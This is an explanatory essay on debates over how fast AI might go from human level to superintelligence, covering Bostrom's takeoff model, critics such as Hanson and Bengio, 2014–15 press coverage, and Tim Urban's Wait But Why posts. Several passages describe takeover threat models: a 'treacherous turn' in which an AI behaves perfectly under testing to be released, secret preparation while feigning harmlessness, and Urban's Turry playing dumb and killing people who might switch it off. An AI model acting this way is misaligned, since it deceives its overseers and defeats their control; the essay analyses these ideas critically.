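Optimisation power is the amount of design effort devoted to improving a system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. It can come from the system itself, the project building it and the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement requires. It can rise or fall as work proceeds. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, the edges are easy and the middle is harder, but the last pieces are easy again because few places are left.

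Bostrom used "crossover" for the point after which most of the effort to improve a system comes from the system itself. An example with invented numbers shows why it matters. Suppose an AI starts with an ability of 1 and adds one unit of effort a month for each unit of its ability, while people supply 10 units a month. Recalcitrance is 10, so ten units of effort raise the AI's ability by 1. The AI reaches the crossover at an ability of 10, when it contributes as much effort as the people do. The table gives the time from the start to three levels of ability.

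| | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only, constant recalcitrance | 9 months | 8 years | 83 years |
| People and AI, constant recalcitrance | 6 months | 23 months | 45 months |
| People and AI, recalcitrance rising in proportion to ability | 30 months | 63 years | 795 years |

With constant recalcitrance, the AI's help makes little difference before the crossover but an enormous one afterwards, when growth becomes nearly exponential and ability doubles about every seven months. In the last row, recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, from 10 at the start to 100 at an ability of 10. The AI does ten times as much work whenever its ability grows tenfold, but each gain also takes ten times as much work, so progress settles at about a tenth of a unit a month. Once the AI does nearly all the work, these two cases correspond to an *r* of 1 and an *r* of 0 in the earlier equation,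 dA/dt = kA^r.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) used the same contrast to argue that an intelligence explosion need not happen. He incorrectly wrote that Bostrom had not mentioned that recalcitrance might increase with intelligence. Bostrom said that people often make the easiest improvements first, and he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was still possible even if recalcitrance rose slightly. But Benthall is right that the conclusion depends on how steeply recalcitrance rises, and Bostrom had no measurements of that.

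In Bostrom's example of an explosion, recalcitrance falls as ability grows. Before the crossover, the system doubles in ability every 18 months. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and just under 18 months after the crossover the system is a thousand times more capable. By his equation, the first tenfold gain takes about fifteen and a half months, the second nearly ten weeks and the third about a week. This is a moderate takeoff by his definitions. The equation gives infinite ability at 18 months, but Bostrom expected physical limits to take effect before then. Ord stresses that each round has a minimum length, which could also rule out such a short final step.

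Bostrom called the formula "merely qualitative", and it has no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance. It is also true by definition, since recalcitrance is the effort divided by the progress it produces. Someone who could measure effort and progress could calculate how recalcitrant AI had been so far, but would still have to guess what would happen beyond human level.

The formula also does not help locate the crossover. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 post by the organiser of an online reading group on the book, gives the example of Google. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spent 0.5% of their working time searching, they would save 0.05% of their time. They would make their next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast, so a company can use its own product every day and still be far from the crossover.

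### The case against a slow takeoff

Bostrom conceded that a fast or moderate takeoff would have no precedent "outside myth and religion". The Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, and the Agricultural Revolution took much longer. He nevertheless thought a slow takeoff improbable, partly because AI might become easier to improve at around human level. He gave several ways in which this could happen:

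- A single missing insight might hold up an otherwise complete system, which would then jump from below human level to far above it.
- A system might combine specialised methods with a weaker general reasoner. Improvements to the reasoner would not show until it overtook the specialised methods, and then the whole system would start to improve at the reasoner's pace.
- People might misjudge the distance. Bostrom quoted Yudkowsky's suggestion that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny on the scale of all possible minds, so an AI might cross it in a month or so.
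- An AI that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at a computer's speed, could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks.
- A project whose AI ran on a personal computer could buy thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars.

Effort would probably increase too. A promising system would attract researchers and money, and after the crossover every gain in the AI's ability would add to the effort. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely. He did not rule out a slow one, because the first human-level AI might need a supercomputer that nobody could cheaply scale up, and Moore's Law might have ended by then.

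The reading group's organiser set out the argument in ten steps and was not convinced. The organiser most doubted the assumption that heavy investment would either cause an explosion by itself or bring the project close to the crossover. Projects often receive more investment without becoming able to supply most of their own improvements. Even the effect of investment on progress is uncertain. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but the trends in several measures of the technology's progress hardly changed. This was one quick comparison, and the organiser had not investigated the reasons.

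Bostrom's list also has problems. One participant in the discussion noted that the points about the hidden reasoner and the village idiot explain why people might overestimate recalcitrance but do not show that it would be low. Another comment asked why an AI that could read so fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. The same question applies to cheap computing power. Perhaps an AI cannot use these resources at all until it passes some threshold, but then someone has to explain the threshold. The objection about reading has held up well, because developers of the large language models of the 2020s trained them on vast amounts of online text from the beginning, leaving no large store of unread text for the first model to reach human level.

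### From a fast takeoff to a single winner

Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let a project achieve complete world domination. A project that used this advantage to suppress its competitors could form a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. The singleton might be an AI, a dictatorship or a democracy.

Bostrom estimated how far ahead a leader might be by looking at the gap between the first and second countries to develop each of six twentieth-century military and space technologies.

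| Technology | Approximate gap |
|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 months |

Even the shortest gap is longer than a takeoff of a few days, so the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else started. In a takeoff lasting decades, several projects would be under way at once.

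A moderate takeoff might or might not let the leading project disable its rival. Bostrom imagined one that lasts a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If the leader is six months ahead, it finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover and could then disable the rival, even though their takeoffs overlapped. With a lead of one month, as in human spaceflight, the rival would already be two months past the crossover when the leader finished.

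Rivals usually catch up by copying, but Bostrom thought a leader could pull too far ahead for them to understand its work. An AI would also have no disgruntled employees to leak its secrets. But he acknowledged in an endnote that a thief could carry a stolen AI away on a portable memory device.

Whoever gains a decisive advantage may also not use it. The United States may have had one for several years after 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons, but it did not take over the world. Bostrom thought an AI might show less restraint. Most people would not bet everything they owned on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI whose goals had no upper limit might accept a large risk of failure for some chance of controlling the world.

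### Which dangers depend on speed

Bostrom's main argument for expecting catastrophe combines the decisive strategic advantage with two claims about goals. His "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi. His "instrumental convergence thesis" is that an agent with almost any final goal has reason to gather resources and remove threats to itself. To such an agent, people could be both a threat and a source of usable atoms.

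Neither claim about goals requires a fast takeoff. An AI that wants more digits of pi has the same reason to acquire computers whether it took a day or fifty years to become superintelligent. What Bostrom called "perverse instantiation", in which an AI satisfies the wording of its goal in a way its makers never wanted, doesn't require a fast takeoff either. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Speed mainly affects whether one AI gets far enough ahead to act on such a goal, and whether people can stop it.

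A gradual takeoff would not remove the danger of deception either. In a "treacherous turn", an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough that resistance would fail. In Bostrom's illustration, which spans years and decades, driverless vehicles and military drones cause accidents that become rarer as engineers make the systems more intelligent. People conclude that more intelligent AI is safer. They then test a much more capable system in a closed environment, where it behaves perfectly in order to be released. The long record of success makes them more confident, but they cannot infer from it what the system will do when they can no longer control it.

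Bostrom's takeover scenario, which *Superintelligence 8* summarises for the same reading group, has four stages. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself, and the AI takes over the improvement, prepares in secret while pretending to be harmless, and then acts openly. The secret preparation could take a long time. But in a gradual takeoff the AI would have to hide it from people who have increasingly good AI themselves, and a weaker system might try the same thing too early and alert them. Bostrom's conclusion that people will probably get only one chance is therefore much stronger if the takeoff is fast.

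*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that a slow takeoff would let researchers experiment with weaker systems first. But it suggests that they might take each small step without evaluating the risk, whereas they might halt a single project that was obviously dangerous.

Some dangers don't depend on anyone suddenly taking control. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes a world in which people have AI more or less under control, the Earth is a protected zone and something like property rights survives. Ordinary people still die out within decades because they are too slow to take part in the economy that AIs run. The author is only moderately confident in this view, and the outcome depends on the protections failing. Bostrom had also written a chapter on worlds with many competing powers,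 including what might happen to wages when machines can do human work.

### Hanson's reply and other critics

Hanson read the book in 2014 and found that it did not answer the objection he had made to Yudkowsky six years earlier. He argued that a small project could overtake the world within weeks only if it became better at improving software than everyone else already working on the problem combined. If better software also helped outsiders write better software, the feedback would not give the project much of a lead. The project could keep its discoveries secret, but would then lose the income from selling them.

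Hanson gave a new explanation of why he thought intelligence could not jump in one place. He described intelligence as an average over many abilities, each of which depends on its own well-made parts, so a much better mind would need thousands of better parts. He compared Bostrom's readers to someone in the year 1000 who had heard that a great power called "industry" was coming and that it involved iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. In nine years of working in AI, Hanson had never seen the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference. He made an exception for brain emulations, which might bring a sudden gain because an emulation that almost works is not very useful.

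Bostrom's year-long takeoff partly answers Hanson's objection. The leading project only has to reach the crossover, where its AI contributes more to its own improvement than outsiders do, a few months before its rivals. It does not have to out-innovate the world at the start, and most of the world's researchers are working on something other than its AI. But an AI could pass the crossover and still contribute much less than all the other programmers in the world, who may be improving its competitors. Bostrom did not show why it would soon overtake them as well. Hanson went too far when he said that Bostrom had simply assumed a local explosion, since Bostrom had argued for one at length, but Hanson had identified the step that needed more support.

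According to AI Impacts, Hanson later also concluded from his earlier point about small insights that human-level AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning. The same summary allows for occasional larger advances, and someone who expects a fast takeoff can argue that AI will be one of them.

The writer Kevin Kelly doubted that faster thinking would speed up progress much, because researchers would soon be waiting for slower processes such as experiments. Bostrom had agreed that growth would take longer if it depended on building new computers or factories. His fastest scenarios rely on better programs or on computers that already exist, so Kelly's objection is weaker there unless the AI has to run long tests on each new program.

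Benthall looked for limits in a single ability, prediction, which he considered essential to most of what a superintelligence might do. A system can improve its calculations only until they are perfectly accurate, and its speed only up to the limit of its hardware. It needs evidence to improve its starting assumptions, and it has to interact with the world to get better evidence. He concluded that a system could not improve itself explosively by rewriting its own code. These limits are real, but they matter only to a system that is already close to them, and Benthall did not estimate how far from them the first human-level AI would be. Bostrom also expected an AI to acquire more hardware and data, which Benthall's argument allows.

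In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) objected to the practical conclusion. He accepted that nobody yet knew how to solve some of the problems that progress in AI would bring, but he did not think this was enough reason to delay AI, because people can reasonably expect to solve some problems that they cannot solve today. Whether that expectation is reasonable for AI depends partly on how much time the takeoff leaves people to find solutions.

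### Readers and reviewers

The book soon reached people who had never followed the mailing lists. Musk recommended it publicly in the summer of 2014. *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), a post of 16 September on the community site MetaFilter, linked to an extract in *Slate* and a review in *Reason*, and introduced the book with references to *Terminator* and *The Matrix*. In a later lecture, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), himself a critic, called it "best-selling" and listed Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking among those who had applauded it. The term "best-selling" doesn't indicate how many copies were sold, and praise from famous readers is not evidence that the takeoff argument is correct.

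Wilks thought science fiction had helped motivate the revival of the idea. Vinge's career lends this some support, but the soundness of the argument does not depend on what inspired it.

Early reviewers paid little attention to the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. By the time Hanson wrote his reply, he had read a few dozen online reviews of the book. Only two of them, both on Goodreads, mentioned his doubt that a single project could outgrow the rest of the world.

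## Hawking, Musk and the news coverage of 2014 and 2015

Many more people probably learned about the idea of runaway AI from the news than from Bostrom's book. Between May 2014 and January 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made six statements about it that newspapers and websites in several countries reported. Most were a few sentences long, so they left out much of the argument Bostrom had made over several chapters.

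### Six statements in nine months

The first article, *Stephen Hawking* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), appeared in the British newspaper *The Independent* on 1 May 2014, while the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas. The headline began with Hawking's name, but he wrote the article with Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They warned readers not to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that "an explosive transition is possible" because, as Good had argued, machines with superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design.

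The article in The Independent gave no figure for how long this transition would take. The four scientists mentioned decades only when discussing the time before it. They asked whether people would respond casually if an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, and complained that humanity was treating AI in much the same way. They also wrote that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, while the long-term effects depend on whether anyone can control it.

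On 3 August, Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) also reproduced a second tweet, in which Musk hoped that people were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*, users shared or favourited the first tweet thousands of times. Musk did not explain in either tweet how an AI would become superintelligent or how quickly.

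He said more on 8 October, when the writer Walter Isaacson interviewed him at a *Vanity Fair* conference in San Francisco. In *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, Geier (2014) quoted him as worrying particularly about a machine involved in "recursive self-improvement" whose "utility function", the measure of success it tries to maximise, was harmful to humanity. Musk's example was a program for getting rid of spam that decides the best method is to get rid of people. Bostrom called this perverse instantiation, and it requires no hatred of people. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* reported that the crowd laughed. Shortlist's *Real life Tony Stark fears AI could 'delete' humans* also quoted Musk as saying that AI was advancing "much faster than almost anyone realises", but he was talking about current research, not how long a takeoff would last.

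Musk's most famous remarks came on 24 October, when he took questions at an aeronautics conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quoted them at length. Musk guessed that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" and was increasingly inclined to favour national or international regulation. He then compared AI developers to a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon he is summoning. He did not mention self-improvement or speed in these remarks. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, nevertheless described AI as a technology that could "quickly spin out of its inventors' control".

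Hawking came closest to describing a takeoff. In a BBC interview broadcast on 2 December 2014, a question about the software he used to speak led him to discuss AI in general. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said that full AI could end the human race. He expected such an AI to "take off" without human help and redesign itself "at an ever increasing rate", though he again gave no duration. He said people could not compete because they were limited by slow biological evolution.

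Hawking's phrase "ever increasing rate" fits a gradual takeoff as well as a hard one. In the earlier example of ten doublings, ability grows by a larger amount each month in all three series, even the one that takes about 113 years. If Hawking meant that the percentage growth rate would rise, his description fits only the series in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and that series still takes nearly two years from human level.

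Gates made the last statement on 28 January 2015, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, after a user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* and Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) both quoted his reply. Gates placed himself "in the camp that is concerned" and said he agreed with Musk. He expected machines to do many jobs before they were superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. He expected them to become intelligent enough to be a concern "a few decades after that".

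| Statement | Self-improvement | Duration | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking and colleagues, May | repeated redesign | none, but "explosive" | "possible" |
| Musk on Twitter, August | not mentioned | none | "potentially" dangerous |
| Musk in San Francisco, October | named, not explained | none | depends on the machine's goal |
| Musk at MIT, October | not mentioned | none | a guess, "probably" |
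| Hawking on the BBC, December | redesign at an increasing rate | none | "would" take off, "could" end humanity |
| Gates on Reddit, January | not mentioned | decades, but not clearly for a takeoff | stated without a probability |

Three of the six statements mentioned self-improvement, but none distinguished between a hard and a gradual takeoff. Only Gates gave an interval, of decades, and he measured it from the time when machines do many jobs, which could be well before they reach human level. A hard takeoff could still follow those decades. His answer sounded more gradual than Hawking's, but Quartz's headline grouped him with Hawking and Musk, and readers could not tell whether the three men expected the same thing.

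The news coverage also left out the question of whether one system would pull ahead. Musk spoke of a machine and Hawking called AI "it", but neither said that a single project would overtake all the others, the claim Hanson had disputed for years.

Hawking's public statements also became less cautious. In an article with three co-authors, he had called an explosive transition possible. Seven months later, he told an interviewer that AI would take off once people had developed it. The interview remark was the one that made headlines, though he may not have changed his mind, since people often drop qualifications in short answers.

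### Robots and a misplaced quotation

Several outlets presented warnings about AI as warnings about robots. Musk had not mentioned robots in his August tweets, but Pasick's article appeared under a headline about them. IBTimes UK described *Superintelligence* as a book that "involves a robot uprising", and The New Daily's *Gates warns of robot rise* (2015) reported Gates's answer on Reddit as concern about "super robots". The focus on robots makes a hard takeoff harder to understand, because companies need time to build robots, whereas the fastest takeoff scenarios depend on software. A reader who imagines robots being manufactured would reasonably expect plenty of warning.

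Latin Post's *Microsoft Founder Bill Gates Calls Artificial Intelligence One of Our Biggest Threats* (2015) made a plainer mistake. It followed Gates's answer directly with a guess that AI was probably our biggest existential threat. Those are almost exactly Musk's words at MIT, and they do not appear in the answer that Quartz printed. The error made Gates sound much more alarmed than he was, since the phrase "existential threat" came from the Reddit user and Gates had written only of "concern".

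Films also shaped some of the coverage. Geier began with *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *The Matrix*, summed them up as stories in which machines "become sentient and decide to wipe out humanity", and wrote that Musk thought this might become reality. But Musk's spam program did not need to be sentient, only good at a badly chosen task. The news agency AFP compared Hawking's warning to the *Terminator* films in *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (Space Daily, 2014). Hawking and Musk were partly responsible for such comparisons. Hawking and his colleagues had used a film to introduce their own article, and Musk told his MIT audience that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*, would be "like a puppy dog" beside the AI he had in mind.

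Even so, the BBC, AFP and The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, passed on the central idea by quoting Hawking's line about a machine that redesigns itself ever faster. They did not explain why this might happen or what might prevent it.

In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book for the journal *Futures*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage (2015) wrote that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas and those of his endorsers "abound in the media". As examples, he cited two opinion articles that claimed to debunk Musk, Gates and others. One appeared on the technology site Gigaom in August 2014, the day after Musk's tweets, and argued that Musk was both right and wrong about AI. The other, published on Business Insider in January 2015, offered seven reasons why Musk was wrong to believe that intelligent robots would one day kill everyone.

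Brundage complained that such articles pointed to the limits of current AI as though that settled the matter. Bostrom thought highly intelligent AI might be decades away, but that making it safe was difficult enough to justify serious research immediately. Brundage's point is a fair defence of Bostrom but a weaker one of Musk, who had said that AI was advancing faster than almost anyone realised. Describing what current systems cannot do is a reasonable reply to that claim. Two articles are also too few to show how common the mistake was.

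In January 2015, a *Popular Science* contributor with the username malachiorion made a similar complaint on Slashdot, arguing that reporters were misreading an open letter on AI safety. In *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*, malachiorion (2015) also accused technology reporters of getting the story wrong "on purpose", which is much harder to establish than the misreading.

### Replies from AI researchers

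AI researchers began to answer in public soon after Musk's tweets. In *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein’s monster*, the British roboticist Alan Winfield (2014) at least addressed the relevant claim, self-improvement. He rejected the belief that machines would become ever cleverer until they reached a singularity, although he illustrated it with Skynet, the hostile computer system in *Terminator*.

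In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, told people to relax about "malevolent AI" and said that researchers were very far from building machines with wills or intentions of their own. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on malevolence, since it also applies to an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Brooks's point about intention is more relevant, because an AI must pursue some goal over a long period to take charge of its own redesign, and a machine that can't do this won't start a takeoff by itself. But his point concerns how soon such a machine might exist, not how fast it would improve.

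MIRI, which had spent years warning about superintelligence, answered Brooks and the philosopher John Searle in January with *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). MIRI credited Brooks with dispelling common myths about current AI but described the wider argument as "a referendum on people's positive or negative associations with the word 'AI'". In its account, people who thought of science fiction saw mad scientists, while people whose job was testing programs that find edges in images saw ignorant technophobes. MIRI was defending its own cause, but its description fits the coverage well.

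Brooks (2015) made a better objection in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, an essay for the website Edge. He called "intelligence" a suitcase word, Marvin Minsky's term for a word into which people pack many meanings. If he is right, it is unclear what it means for a machine to be more intelligent than its designers. Chalmers had anticipated part of this difficulty by restating Good's argument so that it applied to any single ability that helps a system build better systems. None of the six public statements included that step, so their readers had no answer to Brooks.

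Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave a memorable reply in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from early 2015. He said he saw no path "for the software we write to turn evil" and that most people he talked to did not think they were on the way to conscious machines. He said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but he did not know how to work on them productively now. He was more worried that machines might displace workers much faster than industrialisation had.

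In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, Ng repeated the comparison with Mars and used the phrase "evil superintelligence", although the takeoff argument, again, does not depend on AI being evil or conscious. His point about productive work is more serious, since a researcher who cannot tell what future AI will look like may waste a great deal of effort trying to make it safe. But the comparison assumes that the danger arrives gradually. Overpopulation on Mars would develop over generations, in full view, and the colonists could respond when it became a problem. People who feared a hard takeoff thought there might be no time to respond once it began.

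Ng also made a technical argument in an interview with Fortune (2015) that September. He said that fears of superintelligence were overblown because the successful systems of the day relied on supervised learning, in which a program learns to match inputs to outputs from many examples. He considered this very narrow compared with the ways people learn, and thought that researchers had not yet found the right ideas for other kinds of learning. This was a reason to expect human-level AI to arrive late, but not to expect a slow takeoff afterwards. By Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning, a long wait for the right ideas could make the takeoff more sudden.

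*Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), which Popular Science published two days after Gates's comment, also found that time was the "common thread" in researchers' replies. It reported that people who built AI systems were not worried that superintelligence would arrive without warning. One reply was that it "isn't something that will be created suddenly or by accident". Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, distinguished intelligence from autonomy and said Musk's comparison with nuclear weapons was exaggerated but also misinterpreted.

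The magazine was less careful in its own commentary. It mocked the idea that a beneficial mutation might spontaneously set off "runaway superintelligence", but Good and Bostrom had described machines that deliberately design better ones. It also asked how anyone could build a prison for a demon when demons are not real. Critics could refute Musk's demon metaphor much more easily than his remarks about spam.

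Some people questioned whether humans would lose control. Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC he believed people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time", though he admitted that nobody could know what would happen once a machine exceeded human intelligence. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel in 2009, was firmer. The Week's *Bill Gates* quoted him as saying that he fundamentally did not think a loss of control would happen, because people would be "very proactive" in how they used AI systems. Being proactive helps only if people prepare before a fast takeoff or have enough time during a gradual one, and Horvitz left open whether either would happen.

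In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, the computer scientist J. Mark Bishop argued that Hawking was right to see an existential danger in the widespread use of autonomous machines but wrong to worry about a singularity that would make humanity redundant. This distinction is useful because autonomous weapons could be disastrous without ever becoming more intelligent. However, Bishop also described Hawking as warning about self-replicating robots, and neither robots nor replication appears in the BBC's quotations.

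Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, gave the most direct answer to the takeoff argument. In a *Popular Science* passage that Brundage quotes, he suggested that AI research might one day hit "a kind of wall" because the problems would become exponentially more complex, and that human intelligence might face the same wall. Such a wall could explain why whales and elephants, which have larger brains than people, are not superintelligent. If AI research hit the wall, computers might become as clever as people, with much quicker access to knowledge, but no cleverer.

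In Bostrom's terms, Bengio was proposing that recalcitrance rises steeply at around human level. The example of whales and elephants is a good reply to anyone who expects more computing power alone to produce superintelligence. It is a weaker argument about an AI that changes its own design, because a whale's brain differs from a human one in much more than size. Machines that stopped at human level could still run faster than people and work in large numbers. Bengio said that nobody knew enough to make "anything but informed guesses", although the article's headline said that AI researchers knew better.

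## Long explanations for general readers: Wait But Why and the magazines, 2015

In January 2015, news reports covered Hawking, Musk and Gates's worries about AI, but seldom explained why a machine might improve quickly. Tim Urban tried to explain this in two very long posts, illustrated with stick figures, on his blog Wait But Why. The first part of *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015) appeared on 22 January. Urban was new to the subject, and wrote that the post had taken him three weeks because he could not believe what he was reading.

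The essay was widely read despite its length. Muehlhauser (2015), who worked in the field, estimated in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* that the posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the topic since Kurzweil's book. Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, a short notice for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called the essay "a perfect primer for the layperson". BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, recorded an audio version of the first part of Urban's essay for its podcast of course readings. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, named Musk and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg among the blog's fans.

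### From a time traveller to a takeoff

Part 1 on Wait But Why opens with a man from 1750 whom a time traveller brings to 2015. Cars, phones and recorded music shock him so much that he might die. To give someone else an equal shock, he would have to bring a person from about 12,000 BC to 1750, and that person would have to go back more than 100,000 years to find someone to shock as much. Urban called the amount of change needed to cause this shock a "Die Progress Unit". One unit took over 100,000 years among hunter-gatherers, about 12,000 years after farming began, and a couple of hundred years after industrialisation. He attributed the pattern to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns.

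The unit is a joke, but it makes accelerating change easy to picture. It doesn't imply a hard takeoff. The 265 years from 1750 to 2015 are about 1/45 as long as the previous interval, which was about 1/8 as long as the one before it. If the next interval shrank by either factor, it would last about six or 32 years. Urban needed a different argument for a takeoff within hours.

Urban took the idea of a self-improving AI from Good and Bostrom. In a passage that the blogger Kottke (2015) shared in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, an AI at the level of a "village idiot" aims to improve its own intelligence. Once it reaches perhaps Einstein's level, it finds the work easier and makes larger leaps. In the final 90 minutes of Urban's timeline, the AI becomes 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. If it was near human level at the start of those 90 minutes, its intelligence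 doubled about every five minutes.

Part 2 on Wait But Why uses a staircase on which each step is a level of intelligence. Chimpanzees stand two steps below people. A chimpanzee can become familiar with a skyscraper but never grasp that people built it. Urban suggested that a machine two steps above people would be as far beyond them as they are beyond chimpanzees. A machine climbing the staircase might need years to rise one step from the chimpanzee's level, but only hours per step once it was two steps above people. Ten steps above them, it might climb four steps every second.

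If "hours" in Urban's figures means two hours, each step has to take little more than a quarter as long as the last, and the rest of the climb would be over in less than three hours, however tall the staircase was. He gave no evidence for the figures, and he admitted in a footnote that even the animals' positions were a rough guess. The staircase is a good way to show that there may be a lot of room above human intelligence. How quickly anything could climb it depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder, the question Chalmers and Bostrom had struggled with.

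Urban called this outcome "distinctly possible" rather than certain. He also insisted that nobody could know what a superintelligence would do, and that anyone who claimed otherwise had not understood what the word meant, but he then described in some detail what one would do. The essay borrows from all three schools that Yudkowsky had distinguished in 2007: Kurzweil's curve, Vinge's unpredictable future and Good's intelligence explosion.

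### The handwriting machine

Urban's main example was Turry, a machine with a robotic arm at a fictional company with 15 employees. Turry practises writing one note, "We love our customers", and its goal is to write as many as possible while learning to do so more accurately. It improves at the task, then at improving itself. When it asks for a library of casual English, the engineers break a company rule and connect it to the internet for an hour, partly because they fear competitors will overtake them. A month later, everyone on Earth dies within a day, and Turry begins covering the planet with stacks of notes.

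The story corrected the most common mistake in the news coverage, which was to imagine a dangerous AI as hateful or rebellious. Turry kills people because they might switch it off and because it can use their atoms. Urban compared this to killing a lettuce to make a salad, and he told readers that no AI would turn evil the way AIs do in films. Readers who knew only that Musk feared killer robots would have learned much more from the story about what worried Bostrom.

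The story is less helpful as an account of takeoff. Urban wrote that Turry underwent a fast takeoff, but the story skips the step that Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about for weeks, from a useful program to one that can outwit the world. When the engineers connect the machine, they believe it is far below human level. Urban reveals only afterwards that it was already superintelligent and was playing dumb.

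Physical work takes up most of the time that passes in the story. Turry sends DNA designs to laboratories, as the AI does in Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, and needs a month to spread tiny machines over the Earth. Urban thought people could not stop a superintelligence during that month, because it would hide its plans and get around any attempt to contain it. The story therefore depends on secrecy at least as much as on speed.

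It also depends on one small company getting far ahead of everyone else. Following Bostrom, Urban explained that in a fast takeoff a lead of a few days could be enough to suppress all competitors. He did not mention Hanson's objection that a small team would first have to out-innovate the rest of the world. His long reading list includes sceptics such as Paul Allen, Kevin Kelly and the psychologist Gary Marcus, but nothing by Hanson.

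### Kurzweil's dates beside Bostrom's hours

Urban drew on Kurzweil for the trend, the dates and the hopeful half of the essay. He drew on Bostrom for the argument that a machine can be highly intelligent and have any goal, the stages of Turry's secret plan, and the division of takeoffs into slow, moderate and fast. Kurzweil and Bostrom disagreed about how long a takeoff would last, and the essay includes both answers without comparing them.

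| Source of the estimate | From human-level AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Urban's story in Part 1 | 90 minutes for the last stretch |
| Bostrom, as Urban reported him | most likely minutes, hours or days |
| Kurzweil's dates | up to 16 years, from 2029 to 2045 |
| Urban's guess at the typical expert's view | 20 years, from 2040 to 2060 |

The last two rows describe gradual takeoffs. A reader could easily miss this because Urban's chart of experts showed when they expected superintelligence and whether they thought it would turn out well, but not how fast they expected the takeoff to be. He also listed Vinge with Kurzweil among those who expected superintelligence soon, though Vinge thought a hard takeoff likely and Kurzweil expected people to merge slowly with their machines.

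Kurzweil and Bostrom disagreed partly about the takeoff itself, though the other part of the chart made their dispute look like a difference in temperament by putting Kurzweil in "Confident Corner" and Bostrom on "Anxious Avenue". Urban quoted Kurzweil as saying he was confident because superintelligence was emerging from "many diverse efforts" and would be built into people's bodies and brains. That describes a takeoff that is neither local nor sudden. If Kurzweil was wrong about the takeoff, his reassurance about AI's values was much weaker, but Urban presented his argument only as an answer about who would control AI and what its goals would be.

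Urban reported the doubters' argument that each advance in intelligence may be exponentially harder than the last, but presented it only as a reason to expect AI later. Like Allen's complexity brake, this growing difficulty could also make the takeoff gradual.

Urban may have overstated Bostrom's view. According to the essay, Bostrom believed that a fast takeoff was the most likely kind. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had concluded that a slow takeoff, lasting decades or more, was improbable, and that a fast takeoff or a moderate one, which can last years, was more likely.

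The essay did include figures that suggested a slower takeoff. Urban cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom in which the median answer gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years, and a 75% chance within 30. He guessed from these that the typical expert would give a 50% chance within 20 years. A straight line between the two figures reaches 50% at about 19 years, so his guess is reasonable, though the real answers need not lie on a straight line.

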